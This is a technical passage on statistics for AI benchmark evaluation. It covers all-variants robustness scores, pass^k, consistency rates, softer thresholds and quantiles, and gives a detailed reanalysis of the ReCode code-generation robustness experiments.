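Variants lower the score even if they change nothing, because requiring success on *s* exact copies of a task is pass^s, the chance that *s* runs all succeed. The effect can be large. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, with ten runs per task for each configuration. An agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in a single run on average, but its pass^5 was 15.5%. For an agent built on Devstral-2, the figures were 63.5% and 49.1%. ReCode's formula for robust drop would give 55% and 23% for these two agents, even though the tasks were the same in every run.

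Even with the temperature set to 0, the agents' single-run scores had standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, after which the agents tried different solutions.

Gemini 3.8 Flash shows the same thing on CRM-Agent-Bench. It averaged 85.53% but solved only 434 of the 555 tasks, or 78.20%, in all three rounds. In the second and third rounds it solved exactly 480 tasks each time, yet 30 tasks had different results in the two rounds. (An equal chance on every task would have given only about 63% for all three rounds, so its failures, like GPT-4o's on τ-bench, were concentrated on some tasks.)

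The right comparison for an all-variants score is therefore pass^s on the original task, with the same number of runs. Suppose a system solves 80% of original tasks in one run, has a pass^5 of 60% on them, and solves all five variants for 50% of them. Of the 30-point fall, 20 points come from running each task five times and only 10 come from the variants. The robust drop is 38% relative to the single-run rate but 17% relative to pass^5.

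In a related comparison, Banerjee and colleagues kept the tasks the same but replaced the language model that plays the customer with one that could word its messages differently. The replacement changed 6.6% to 13.5% of results, depending on the agent, but two rounds with the same simulated customer also differed on 4.9% to 9.6% of results. Averaged over the six agents, about 10% of results changed with the replacement and 8% without it. Most of the changes would therefore have happened anyway, although the replacement produced somewhat more of them for every agent.

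Other researchers also make this distinction. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) treats success over repeated identical runs and success over reworded instructions as separate dimensions of an agent's reliability. *Compared to What?* (2026), which tests how changes to medical prompts affect models' triage advice, uses both repeated sampling of the unchanged prompt and paraphrases as baselines. Some changes had effects larger than sampling noise but indistinguishable from those of an ordinary paraphrase. An evaluator therefore needs both baselines to attribute a change in results to a particular type of variant, such as one that changes the patient's described circumstances.

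Comparing the score with pass^s shows how much the variants lower it, but not how. One agent might always solve nine wordings out of ten and always fail the tenth, while another solves every wording 90% of the time. If each variant is drawn independently at random and run once, both agents have an expected score of $0.9^s$. Telling them apart requires repeated runs on the same wording.

### What passing every variant shows

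A system that passes all five variants of a task may still be quite unreliable on it. With a true success rate of 0.55, it would pass all five about 5% of the time, so five passes don't rule out that rate at the conventional 5% level. More generally, after *s* passes and no failures, the lowest rate not ruled out at this level is $0.05^{1/s}$.

| Passes without a failure | Lowest success rate not ruled out |
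|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 29 | 0.90 |
| 59 | 0.95 |
| 299 | 0.99 |

The evaluator needs 299 passes in a row to rule out pass rates below 0.99. This figure comes from the exact binomial bound, which Mahmud and colleagues recommend over Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, because the exact bound is tighter. After 20 passes out of 20, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of about 0.73 on the pass rate, while the exact bound gives 0.86.

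The bounds treat each task separately, but results on the other tasks also help estimate a task's success rate. If a system's success rates follow the graded system's distribution, the tasks on which it passes five variants have an average success rate of 0.93, and only 5% of them have a rate below 0.81. Five passes on a task are therefore stronger evidence of a high success rate when the system does well on the benchmark overall.

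The uniform system has the same 0.9 chance of solving each variant of every task, so which 59% of tasks it gets credit for after five variants is a matter of luck. Solving all five variants of a task is therefore no evidence that the system is more reliable on that task than on the others. If the evaluator published a list of "robust" and "fragile" tasks, a second evaluation would produce a different list. The ratio $A(s+1)/A(s)$ is the chance that a system will solve the next variant of a task after solving all of the first *s*. With *s* at 5, it is 0.90 for the uniform system, 0.93 for the graded one and 1 for the all-or-nothing one.

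### Spending a fixed budget

An evaluator who can afford 20 runs on a task could test 20 variants once each or five variants four times each. Mahmud and colleagues prove that, for estimating the average over randomly drawn variants, running each variant once is best. With *N* variants and *K* runs on each, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N} + \frac{\nu}{NK}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures how much the success rate varies between variants, and $\nu$ measures how much results vary between runs on the same variant. If the total number of runs *NK* is fixed, the first term shrinks as *N* grows, while the second stays the same.

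For the agent that always solves 90% of wordings and always fails the others, running twenty variants once each gives a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. Running five variants four times each gives 13.4 points, because repeated runs of the same variant always give the same result. For the agent with a 90% chance of solving each wording, both plans give 6.7 points. For a fixed total number of runs, using more variants can therefore reduce the standard error substantially and never increases it.

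The estimator for *s* variants out of *n* also needs newly drawn variants, since two runs on the same wording don't count as two independent variants. To compare variants with the original, the evaluator must use some of the available runs to repeat the original. Mahmud and colleagues split their runs equally, with 20 on the original and one on each of 20 variants.

Their proof accounts only for the resources used by runs. New variants may also take a lot of work to prepare, particularly if somebody has to check each one by hand, as Cao and colleagues did. If preparing a variant takes *a* times the resources of one run, the best number of runs per variant is $\sqrt{a\nu/\sigma^2}$, by the standard formula for two-stage sampling. For example, if $a = 9$ and $\nu = \sigma^2$, the best number is three.

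Repeated runs are also the only option when the evaluator cares about particular wordings. To find out whether an agent reliably handles the five phrasings in a company's help menu, the evaluator has to run it several times on each one and multiply the five pass rates.

If a benchmark is meant to represent a wider range of work, adding variants or repeats can't make up for having too few tasks. For 30 competition mathematics problems with five runs each, Tironi and colleagues' 95% intervals were 25 to 30 percentage points wide, partly because they include uncertainty from the choice of problems.

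### Fixed lists, random samples and searches

The meaning of an all-variants score also depends on how the evaluator chose the variants. If everyone uses the same fixed list, the score is easy to reproduce, but it only measures performance on that list, and another list of the same length could give a very different result. A longer list is also more likely to include an invalid variant, one that isn't equivalent to the others.

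Mahmud and colleagues stress that a random sample of variants supports conclusions about the distribution it was drawn from, but not about the worst case over all equivalent variants. An agent that passes 299 randomly drawn typo variants may still fail on one particular typo every time. Its results on typos also don't measure how well it handles paraphrases.

Finding the worst case requires a search that uses the system's results to decide which variant to try next. Wang and colleagues chose random variants for ReCode instead, because searches take more computation and it is hard to keep their variants natural. A search also makes *s* a poor guide to how strict the test was. Twenty variants from a search that has discarded thousands of easy ones are far harder than twenty random ones. Even if a search finds no failure, one may still exist.

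Predicting the hardest variant would avoid the need to run the system on all of them. Cao and colleagues tried this on RobustAlpacaEval with seven models that are now old. They first checked whether different models had the same worst phrasing. All three Llama models did for 2% of requests, and the two Gemma models did for 13%. If the worst phrasing were random among the eleven, three models would agree on about 1% of requests and two models on about 9%, so even models from the same family agreed only slightly more often than chance.

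Using the model itself to predict which phrasings would work better did not help much either. Cao and colleagues tested whether a model did worse on phrasings that it found less predictable as text, and found positive and negative correlations about equally often. A small network trained on a Llama model's internal activity was close to chance at picking the better of two phrasings. Models asked which of two phrasings would lead to a better response were right 50–53% of the time, and the highest accuracy was 59% even when the choice was between the best and worst phrasings.

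Run-to-run randomness could explain some of this. If a phrasing came last only because the model happened to write a poor response to it, no feature of the phrasing could have predicted that. Cao and colleagues' comparisons don't separate these cases from phrasings that consistently get poor responses.

They also tried to avoid the problem by having the model combine its predictions for all eleven phrasings at every token. This produces one response per request, so the worst score equals the average and no longer depends on the number of phrasings scored. For Llama-2-70B-chat, the worst score rose from 9.4% to 31.4%, slightly above its previous average. But for the 13B model, the new score of 17.3% was well below its previous average of 24.0%. The method also takes several times as much computation.

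Later researchers have continued to look for predictors of how much a paraphrase lowers the success rate. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) examines models that control robots, and relates the drop for each paraphrase to the paraphrase's length, its similarity to the training instruction and whether a person judged it equivalent. The estimates for individual paraphrases are noisy because each has only about eight attempts. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) considers the opposite problem of choosing the best paraphrase, and describes a reliable method as still difficult to devise.

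Without a good predictor, a search has to rely on trial runs, which can mislead. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on every wording. If the evaluator tries 20 wordings once each, there is an 88% chance that at least one fails and looks like a weakness, even though no wording is harder than the others. To check whether a suspect wording really is harder, the evaluator can run it several more times and compare the results with the same number of new runs on the original.

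## How the score relates to consistency rates, averages and quantiles

Suppose an evaluator runs a system once on each of five variants of 100 tasks and counts how many variants it solves for each task. An invented tally might look like this:

| Variants solved | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 10 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 60 |

Many published scores are summaries of a tally like this one:

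| Summary | How to calculate it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All-variants score | tasks with 5 solved | 60% |
| At least four of five | tasks with 4 or 5 solved | 76% |
| At least one of five | tasks with 1 or more solved | 90% |
| Average over variants | 394 passes out of 500 runs | 78.8% |
| Cross-variant consistency rate | tasks with 0 or 5 solved | 70% |
| 20th percentile of tasks | the 20th task, counting up from the fewest solved | 3 of 5 variants |

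A task can be counted as solved when at least *t* of its five variants are solved, and the all-variants score is the strictest case, *t* = 5. For *t* from one to five, the scores here are 90%, 86%, 82%, 76% and 60%. Their mean is 78.8%, which always equals the average over variants because a task with, say, three variants solved meets exactly three of the five thresholds. *Beyond pass@k* proves a continuous version for repeated runs. It plots the share of tasks with a success rate of at least τ, for every τ from 0 to 1, and shows that the area under the curve equals the average success rate. If one system's curve is never below another's, that system scores at least as high on the average and at every threshold. If the curves cross, the ranking may depend on the threshold.

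These rules are also quantiles of each task's own results. When a task's five results are sorted with failures first, the lowest is a pass only if all five are passes, the second-lowest only if at least four are, and the median only if at least three are.

### From the average to the all-variants score

With two variants per task, the average and the disagreement rate determine the all-variants score exactly. Let *M* be the average, *D* the share of tasks on which the system solves one variant and fails the other, and *A* the all-variants score. A task with both variants solved adds 1 to the average and a split task adds ½, so

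$$M = A + \tfrac{1}{2}D, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad A = M - \tfrac{1}{2}D.$$

A system that averages 80% and disagrees with itself on 20% of tasks solves both variants of 70%.

With more than two variants, a split task doesn't always add exactly a half to the average. The general formula is $A = M - Dm$, where *m* is the average success rate on the split tasks. In the tally above, the system solves 63% of the variants of its 30 split tasks. These tasks contribute 18.8 points to the average, and subtracting them gives $A$ = 60%.

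If only the average is available, it still limits what the score can be. With *N* tasks and *s* variants, the system has $sN(1-M)$ failures in total. Each unsolved task uses up at least one of them, so at most that many tasks can be unsolved. And since every fully solved task adds its full weight to the average, the score can't exceed *M*:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - s(1-M)\bigr) \;\le\; A \;\le\; M.$$

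For an average of 90%, the score must be between 80% and 90% with two variants per task, and between 50% and 90% with five. With ten, it can be zero if the system fails exactly one variant of every task. The lower limit for five variants is below the 59% in the last section because that figure was an expected score for independently drawn variants, whereas in a particular set of results every failure may fall on a different task.

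Real models with similar averages do differ. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on paraphrased questions with greedy decoding. These are three of their results on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, with consistency rates calculated from the other columns:

| Model | Average (%) | All wordings right (%) | At least one right (%) | Consistency rate (%) |
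|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 73.7 | 58.5 | 85.7 | 72.8 |
| Qwen-3 14B, reasoning on | 74.3 | 64.8 | 78.8 | 86.0 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, reasoning on | 20.5 | 8.9 | 35.3 | 73.6 |

GPT-4.1 and the larger Qwen model have almost the same average, but Qwen's all-variants score is six points higher. GPT-4.1 was right on some wordings and wrong on others for 27% of questions, compared with 14% for Qwen. The comparison is approximate because GPT-4.1 was scored on 405 questions and Qwen on 293.

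The average can rise while the all-variants score falls. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a contract supports, contradicts or doesn't mention a given statement. When Claude Sonnet 5 received each of 30 questions in twelve identical requests, it averaged 82.5% and got 24 questions right every time. When the twelve requests were split evenly among four formats, it averaged 85.3% but got only 22 right every time. The two-question difference could easily be chance, but the example shows that the two scores can move in opposite directions.

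### What a consistency rate leaves out

A system is consistent on a task if it solves every variant or fails every variant. The consistency rate is therefore the all-variants score plus the share of tasks on which the system fails every variant. A system that always fails has a consistency rate of 100% and an all-variants score of zero.

In the TruthfulQA table, GPT-4.1 and the small Qwen model have almost equal consistency rates, but their averages are 53 points apart. GPT-4.1 gets every variant right on 58.5% of questions and every variant wrong on 14.3%, which gives a consistency rate of 72.8%. The small Qwen model's rate is 73.6%, with every variant right on 8.9% of questions and every variant wrong on 64.7%. The all-variants score is the consistency rate minus the all-wrong share, so it can't be worked out from the consistency rate alone.

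Other measures of consistency give partial credit. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses the share of pairs of variants on which the results differ, and subtracting this from 1 gives the share that agree. For repeated runs of the same task, Rabanser and colleagues use $(2p-1)^2$, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. For five results these measures compare as follows:

| Passes out of five | Same result throughout? | Pairs that agree | $(2p-1)^2$ |
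|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

What a 60% consistency rate means thus depends on the definition. But one pass and four passes count the same under all three definitions, so none of them can replace a measure of success, and neither can ReCode's robust relative.

The average minus half the share of disagreeing pairs gives the expected all-variants score for two variants picked at random from those tested. For a task with four passes out of five, the average is 0.8 and four of the ten possible pairs disagree, so the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. This matches the six pairs out of ten in which both variants pass. The expected score for three or more variants can't in general be calculated from the average and the share of disagreeing pairs.

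Mahmud and colleagues measure consistency by the variance between variants, $\sigma^2$ in the last section. By this definition, an agent with a 50% chance of solving each variant is perfectly consistent, although it would get the same result on all five variants only one time in 16.

A consistency rate can leave out tasks that the system never solves, so that constant failure doesn't count as consistency. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) does this for repeated attempts by dividing the share of tasks solved on every attempt by the share solved at least once, and calls the result stability. The same ratio for the TruthfulQA results is 0.68 for GPT-4.1 and 0.25 for the small Qwen model. The ratio still doesn't measure success, since a system that solves one task every time and never solves any other would score 1.

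More consistent models are not always more accurate. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* compared 34 models on paraphrased multiple-choice questions. Consistency and accuracy had a correlation of 0.79 among models with more than about 15 billion parameters, but −0.51 among smaller ones. The paper suggests that weak models repeat the same answer whatever the wording, but doesn't explain why the most consistent of them are the least accurate. The reason may be that some always pick the same option. Four of the weakest models have the same accuracy as one another on each of the six benchmarks, averaging 24%, as they would if they all chose the same option every time. The paraphrases kept the options in their original order, so such a model's all-variants score would equal its average accuracy of 24%.

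### Agreement in correctness, answers and actions

Two different wrong answers count as consistent when only correctness is compared. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Faghih and colleagues measured how often a model gave its most common result across different wordings of the same problem. For Qwen-3 0.6B without reasoning, the share was 84.0% when answers were classed only as right or wrong, but 66.7% when the actual numbers were compared, because the model often gave several different wrong answers. For GPT-4.1, which made few mistakes, the shares were 94.7% and 93.6%.

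The choice of measure also affects how alarming a result looks. Faghih and colleagues report that Qwen-3 1.7B had the same accuracy on the original TruthfulQA questions as under a majority vote over the wordings, yet the two verdicts differed on 23% of questions. They graded answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Their other figures imply that about 5.7% of questions were correct only in the original wording and another 5.7% only under the majority vote. The other half of the changes must have been between incorrect and not attempted, which doesn't affect an all-variants score.

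A model that gives the same answer every time may still be wrong. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) found that a model was consistent but incorrect in 5–7% of cases, depending on how much consistency the paper required. In 77.7% of those cases, the model gave the identical wrong answer to all three variants, which a majority vote can't correct. Zhang and colleagues also found that agreement and correctness can rank systems differently. On a further 93 contract questions, Jev, a system that chooses from listed answers, gave the same answer all twelve times on 84, compared with 76 for Claude Sonnet 5. But Sonnet was right all twelve times on 70 questions, compared with 67 for Jev.

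Agents can also be consistent in their actions. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models on 19 office tasks, such as looking up a colleague's address and sending a message. Each model ran each task ten times, for 1,140 runs in total. Each task's wording stayed the same, so the study measures run-to-run randomness, not sensitivity to phrasing.

Yagubyan compared the sequences of tools that the agent used. The similarity of two runs is 1 − d/n, where d is the fewest tools one would have to add, remove or replace to turn one sequence into the other, and n is the length of the longer sequence. For example, if one run searches the email, looks up a contact and creates a calendar event, and another skips the contact lookup, their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Similarity averaged 0.87 over all tasks and models. The details given to the tools, such as search terms,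 agreed less, averaging 0.69.

Agents with more stable tool sequences succeeded more often, with correct results in 90.2% of runs for the more stable combinations of model and task and 61.2% for the less stable ones. Agreement in the details had no significant relationship with success. Yagubyan proposes tool stability as a sign of reliability that needs no answer key, and argues that the results rule out the worry that agents are consistently wrong.

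That claim is too strong. About one run in ten failed even in the more stable group, and an agent that always uses the same wrong tool gets a perfect similarity score. The correlation between stability and success was only 0.32, so stability accounts for about a tenth of the variation in success. The grading also requires certain tools, so an agent that sometimes omits one is automatically both less stable and less successful. The text describes the two groups as halves, but a chart caption gives the same percentages for the top and bottom thirds, and comparing thirds would exaggerate the contrast.

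Other studies of repeated runs did find agents that were consistently wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) identified 61 cases in which a model acted consistently on a question that most models got wrong. The scoring marked 52 of them incorrect, though about 30% of those 52 were right answers in a different form. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) ran coding agents on 50 tasks and classed Llama 4 as reliable but wrong on 33 of them and GPT-5 on 19. The agents' repairs resembled one another much more on these tasks than on tasks where they failed only sometimes.

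### The case for softer rules

An all-variants score treats solving four variants out of five the same as solving none. This discards more information when the systems are weaker. Suppose two systems have similar success rates, each system's rate is the same on every task, and each task has five independent variants. If both systems succeed about 90% of the time, an evaluator needs roughly 25% more tasks to tell them apart by the all-variants score than by the average. If both succeed about half the time, the evaluator needs roughly six times as many tasks, because nearly every task counts as a failure.

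A less strict rule also reduces the effect of faulty variants on the score. Suppose 2% of variants are accidentally impossible, and a perfect system solves all the others. With five variants per task, its average is 98%, but its all-variants score is about 90%. Requiring only four of the five would raise that score to 99.6%. With 38 variants per task, the number in ReCode's docstring category, the all-variants score falls to 46%.

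Softer rules, which require only a certain share of variants to be solved, are also less sensitive to the number of variants. If a system has a 90% chance of solving each variant, it solves at least four out of five 92% of the time and at least eight out of ten 93% of the time. Its chance of solving every variant falls from 59% with five variants to 35% with ten. As the number of variants grows, the score under a rule that requires 80% of them approaches the share of tasks on which the system's success rate is above 80%, provided few tasks have a success rate right at 80%.

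Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, introduced such a rule for repeated attempts at mathematics problems. The same formula works for randomly drawn variants. If a system passes *c* of a task's *n* variants, the estimated chance that it would pass at least *t* of *s* is

$$\sum_{j=t}^{s}\binom{c}{j}\binom{n-c}{s-j}\Big/\binom{n}{s}.$$

Setting *t* equal to *s* gives the all-variants estimate from the last section, and setting *t* to 1 gives the chance of at least one pass. The system in that section that passed nine of ten variants had an estimate of 0.5 for passing all five variants in a group of five. Its estimate for passing at least four of five is 1, since no group of five can contain more than one failure.

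The choice of threshold can change which model ranks higher. Liu and colleagues ran each model 48 times on LiveMathBench, a set of competition and examination problems, and estimated its results for 16 attempts. These two models from 2024 changed places:

| Model | At least 8 of 16 (%) | At least 12 of 16 (%) | All 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.9 | 47.3 | 31.0 |
| Mistral Large | 39.4 | 37.1 | 32.9 |

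Mistral was much less likely to solve a problem at least half the time, but slightly more likely to solve one every time. Liu and colleagues also average the scores for thresholds above one half, which reduces the influence of any single threshold but makes the result harder to interpret.

Softer rules are a problem for people who need every phrasing to work. If thousands of customers ask a bank to block a stolen card, a system that handles 80% of phrasings will fail to block some of the cards, but the task would still count as solved under a rule that requires four out of five variants.

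A softer rule can also hide a kind of phrasing that always fails. Suppose one of the five variants of every task imitates the way non-native speakers write, and the system fails only that variant. Its average is 80%, and it scores 100% under the four-of-five rule. The all-variants score is zero, which shows a problem, but it would also be zero if the system failed one random variant of each task. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator has to calculate the success rate for each kind of variant separately. In the first case the rates are 100% for four kinds and 0% for the fifth, while in the second they are all about 80%.

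### Quantiles over phrasings

Success rates for each phrasing can also be summarised by quantiles. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this for prompt templates, which are fixed wordings and layouts that an evaluator puts around every question. Each template has its own accuracy on the whole benchmark, and the median of these accuracies describes typical performance. The paper suggests using the 95th percentile for an expert at writing prompts and the 5th for an ordinary user. These quantiles can't be calculated from a tally of variants solved per task, because the tally doesn't record which variants failed.

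Measuring them directly is expensive. Running 100 templates on MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, takes 1.4 million runs per model. Maia Polo and colleagues' method, PromptEval, runs a small sample of the combinations, spread evenly over templates and questions. It then fits a statistical model from educational testing, whose simplest version is

$$P(\text{template } i \text{ gets question } j \text{ right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}.$$

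Here $\theta_i$ measures how well the template works and $\beta_j$ how hard the question is. The method uses the fitted probabilities to fill in the missing results, then calculates each template's accuracy and the quantiles of those accuracies. It gives accurate estimates with about as many runs as two to four ordinary single-template evaluations. Estimating the median takes the fewest runs. Extreme quantiles take more, including the low ones that are most relevant to users whose template happens to work poorly.

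The worst template's accuracy can't be lower than the all-variants score, because any task solved with every template is also solved with the worst one. But it can be much higher. For example, if one template works only for half the tasks and another works only for the other half, both have 50% accuracy and the all-variants score is zero. PromptEval's formula can't represent this pattern, because it assumes that a better template improves the odds of success by the same factor on every task.

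*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) instead estimates how many prompts in a benchmark have a success rate above a chosen threshold over repeated runs, and uses the results so far to choose which prompts to run next. An evaluator could adapt this method to variants by drawing a new one for each run. High thresholds are difficult for this method too. With a 95% threshold on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, estimates from few runs depended heavily on the method's starting assumptions and were well below the true count.

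## Experiments on code generation

Wang and colleagues ran ReCode on nine models from 2021 and 2022. Six were versions of CodeGen, with about 2, 6 or 16 billion parameters. Each size came in a "multi" version, trained on several programming languages, and a "mono" version, trained further on Python. The other three were GPT-J and two sizes of InCoder. The best of the nine, CodeGen-16B-mono, solved only 50 of HumanEval's 164 original tasks, so the results don't show what AI can do now. But Wang and colleagues published a separate score for every variant type, so readers can still use the results to see what lowers an all-variants score.

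The tasks came from HumanEval and from MBPP, which has nearly a thousand exercises. Each model wrote one program per prompt with greedy decoding, for up to five variants of each type. CodeGen-16B-mono solved the original but failed a variant in each of these cases:

| Category | Change to the prompt | What the program should do | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | typos, such as "smeller" for "smaller" | return the decimal part of a number | returned the whole number |
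| Function name | `remove_lowercase` became `removeLowercase` | remove lowercase letters | changed all letters to lowercase |
| Code syntax | an added loop that runs zero times | write a number in another base | ran forever |
| Code format | an empty line after the given code | square or cube some list entries, then add up the list | left the other entries out of the sum |

In the syntax example, the prompt ended just after the added loop. The model wrote only an empty line, as if the function were finished.

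### Scores by category

These are CodeGen-16B-mono's scores when a task counts as solved only if the model solves every variant in the category:

| Category | HumanEval originals (%) | All variants (%) | Robust drop (%) | MBPP originals (%) | All variants (%) | Robust drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 30.5 | 12.8 | 58 | 40.7 | 16.3 | 60 |
| Function name | 30.5 | 21.3 | 30 | 40.7 | 27.9 | 31 |
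| Code syntax | 54.9 | 15.9 | 71 | 57.1 | 3.8 | 93 |
| Code format | 54.9 | 35.4 | 36 | 57.1 | 40.3 | 29 |

Robust pass and robust drop can rank models differently. On HumanEval's docstring variants, CodeGen-16B-mono fell from 50 solved tasks to 21 when every variant had to be solved, and CodeGen-2B-mono fell from 38 to 20. The larger model's robust pass is higher by one task, but its robust drop is also larger (58% against 47%). On the syntax variants, GPT-J had the smallest drop of all nine models, at 68%, but it solved only 13 tasks under the stricter count, compared with 26 for CodeGen-16B-mono. Someone choosing between these two would want CodeGen-16B-mono. Robust drop is more informative about how much a model's ordinary score depends on the exact prompt.

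Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models do better in the worst case but may be overfitting, because their results also flip more often between the original and the variants. More flips don't imply overfitting, since they are to be expected from a model that solves more originals and so has more successes to lose. From CodeGen-2B-mono to CodeGen-16B-mono, the average robust pass over all categories and both benchmarks rose from about 17% to 22%, while the average robust drop, the share of original successes lost on the variants, hardly changed (50% and 51%).

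Wang and colleagues also suggest that CodeGen's more diverse training data explains why it had a higher robust pass than InCoder and GPT-J at the same size. That is possible, but the three families differ in other ways too, and they left separating the causes to later work.

### How kind and number mix

For CodeGen-16B-mono on HumanEval, the scores for the ten docstring types work out to these numbers of tasks:

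| Docstring change | Variants per task | Tasks with every variant solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (original) | – | 50 |
| Future tense | 1 | 51 |
| Past tense | 1 | 50 |
| Changed word endings | 5 | 44 |
| Back-translation through German | 1 | 40 |
| Added synonyms | 5 | 37 |
| Swapped neighbouring characters | 5 | 34 |
| Words replaced by synonyms | 5 | 33 |
| Keyboard typos | 5 | 31 |
| Added or missing spaces | 5 | 29 |
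| Random capital letters | 5 | 29 |
| All ten types together | 38 | 21 |

Wang and colleagues didn't publish scores for individual variants, so their results don't show whether one swapped-character variant does more damage than one back-translation. Swapped characters leave 34 tasks solved and back-translation leaves 40, but the model had to solve five swapped-character variants of each task and only one back-translation. A single swapped-character variant would reduce the count by at most 16 tasks on average, and the reduction might well be smaller than the ten tasks lost to back-translation.

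The number of variants matters less than it might, because different variants often cause failures on the same tasks. The model solved 21 of the 50 tasks under all ten types of variant. If each type caused failures independently of the others, it would have solved only two or three. Five whitespace variants alone reduce the count to 29, and the other 33 variants reduce it by only eight more. The model evidently solved some tasks however the description was altered, while many different changes could make it fail on others.

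### Which category comparisons hold up

Some comparisons between categories hold up despite the unequal numbers of variants and the easier originals for syntax and format.

Docstring changes lower scores more than function-name changes do. Both categories use the same originals, and they share five variant types, with five variants each: keyboard typos, swapped characters, random capitals, changed word endings and replaced synonyms. Over the nine models, that gives 45 matched comparisons on HumanEval. The docstring version had the lower score in 42 of them, with one tie. Wang and colleagues altered characters and words at the same rate in both places, so docstrings, which are much longer, ended up with more changes. The result therefore doesn't show that models are more sensitive to docstrings than to names.

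Wang and colleagues chiefly stress that models are most sensitive to changes in syntax. Almost all of this sensitivity comes from dead code, meaning added code that never runs, such as a loop with zero repetitions. For CodeGen-16B-mono on HumanEval, the five dead-code variants alone bring the score down from 54.9% to 15.9%, which is also the score for the whole syntax category. The two scores are equal for six of the nine models, so every task these models solve in all its dead-code variants is also solved in all its other syntax variants. None of the other five syntax types brings CodeGen-16B-mono below 47.0%, while randomly placed empty lines, a format change, bring it down to 45.7%.

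Dead code is clearly harmful, though. On both benchmarks, every model scored lower with the five dead-code variants than with all ten format variants combined, starting from the same originals. Wang and colleagues note that dead code misleads models most when they have to continue writing directly after it, as in the endless loop example.

Whether syntax or docstring changes do more harm can depend on the metric. On HumanEval, CodeGen-16B-mono had a lower robust pass for docstrings (12.8% against 15.9%) but a larger robust drop for syntax (71% against 58%). On MBPP the two metrics agree. All nine models had a lower robust pass for syntax, even though the syntax tests started from easier prompts and used fewer variants.

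Wang and colleagues also found larger average drops on MBPP than on HumanEval in every category, and attributed this to MBPP's more varied coding style. The differences are small for function names and format. The difference for syntax is larger, with an average drop of 93% on MBPP and 73% on HumanEval, and may have a simpler explanation. MBPP prompts with dead code added are less similar to their originals on a standard measure of code similarity (0.72, compared with 0.85 on HumanEval), which suggests that the added block makes up more of the code in MBPP.

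### Why five variants

Wang and colleagues based their recommendation of five variants on a test of CodeGen-16B-mono with one to ten variants per type. As variants were added, robust drop and robust relative rose most for docstrings and syntax, where random changes can produce the widest variety of prompts. Five is a practical choice because computation grows in proportion to the number of variants, but there is no sign that the score levels off at five.

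Raising the number of variants per random type from one to ten increases the docstring category from 10 variants per task to 73, but the format category only from 6 to 15, because five of its six types always give the same result. The format curve is therefore flatter partly because of the test's design.

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues used sampling at a temperature of 0.2, with one variant of each type and 100 programs per prompt. Comparing its results with the main ones gives an idea of how much run-to-run randomness can matter:

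| Category | Sampling: variants per task | Robust pass (%) | Greedy: variants per task | Robust pass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 10 | 14.3 | 38 | 12.8 |
| Function name | 6 | 18.3 | 26 | 21.3 |
| Code syntax | 6 | 24.4 | at most 26 | 15.9 |
| Code format | 6 | 35.7 | 10 | 35.4 |

The scores on the originals were almost the same under both methods, but the function-name score was lower with six variants than with 26. Extra variants can't raise this score, so the most likely explanation is that sampling itself caused some failures. Even at a low temperature, sampling can apparently lower the score as much as 20 extra mild variants do. Increasing the number of programs per prompt from one to 100 changed these scores by at most about 2.5 percentage points, so one sampled program per prompt already gives a fair estimate for the benchmark as a whole.

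### Java, C++ and JavaScript

*A Multi-Language Perspective* extends ReCode to three more programming languages. It uses 29 variant types in total and 28 in any one language. With five variants of each type, that makes 140 prompts per task. Four of its six models are versions of InCoder and CodeGen that Wang and colleagues had also tested. The other two, Magicoder and Qwen2.5-Coder, are newer and have about 7 billion parameters.

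The study also replaces the tests in HumanEval's translations, about seven per task, with more than 700 per task, adapted from a stricter Python collection called EvalPlus. The extra tests catch programs that work only on ordinary inputs. For example, one Fibonacci function passed the original tests but timed out computing the 90th number. Between 30 and 50 of the reference solutions in each language also needed correcting.

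Alongside the all-variants score, the study reports a softer one that requires only three of the five variants of each type. These are the results for Java under the strict tests:

| Category | Magicoder: originals (%) | 5 of 5 (%) | 3 of 5 (%) | Qwen2.5-Coder: originals (%) | 5 of 5 (%) | 3 of 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 63 | 42 | 56 | 55 | 27 | 47 |
| Function name | 63 | 51 | 62 | 55 | 30 | 51 |
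| Code syntax | 86 | 57 | 62 | 77 | 55 | 64 |
| Code format | 86 | 79 | 83 | 77 | 69 | 81 |

Most of the loss disappears under the softer rule, except for syntax. For example, Magicoder's function-name score falls by twelve points when all five variants must pass, but by one point when three are enough. Models must therefore have failed every variant of a type much less often than they missed only a few.

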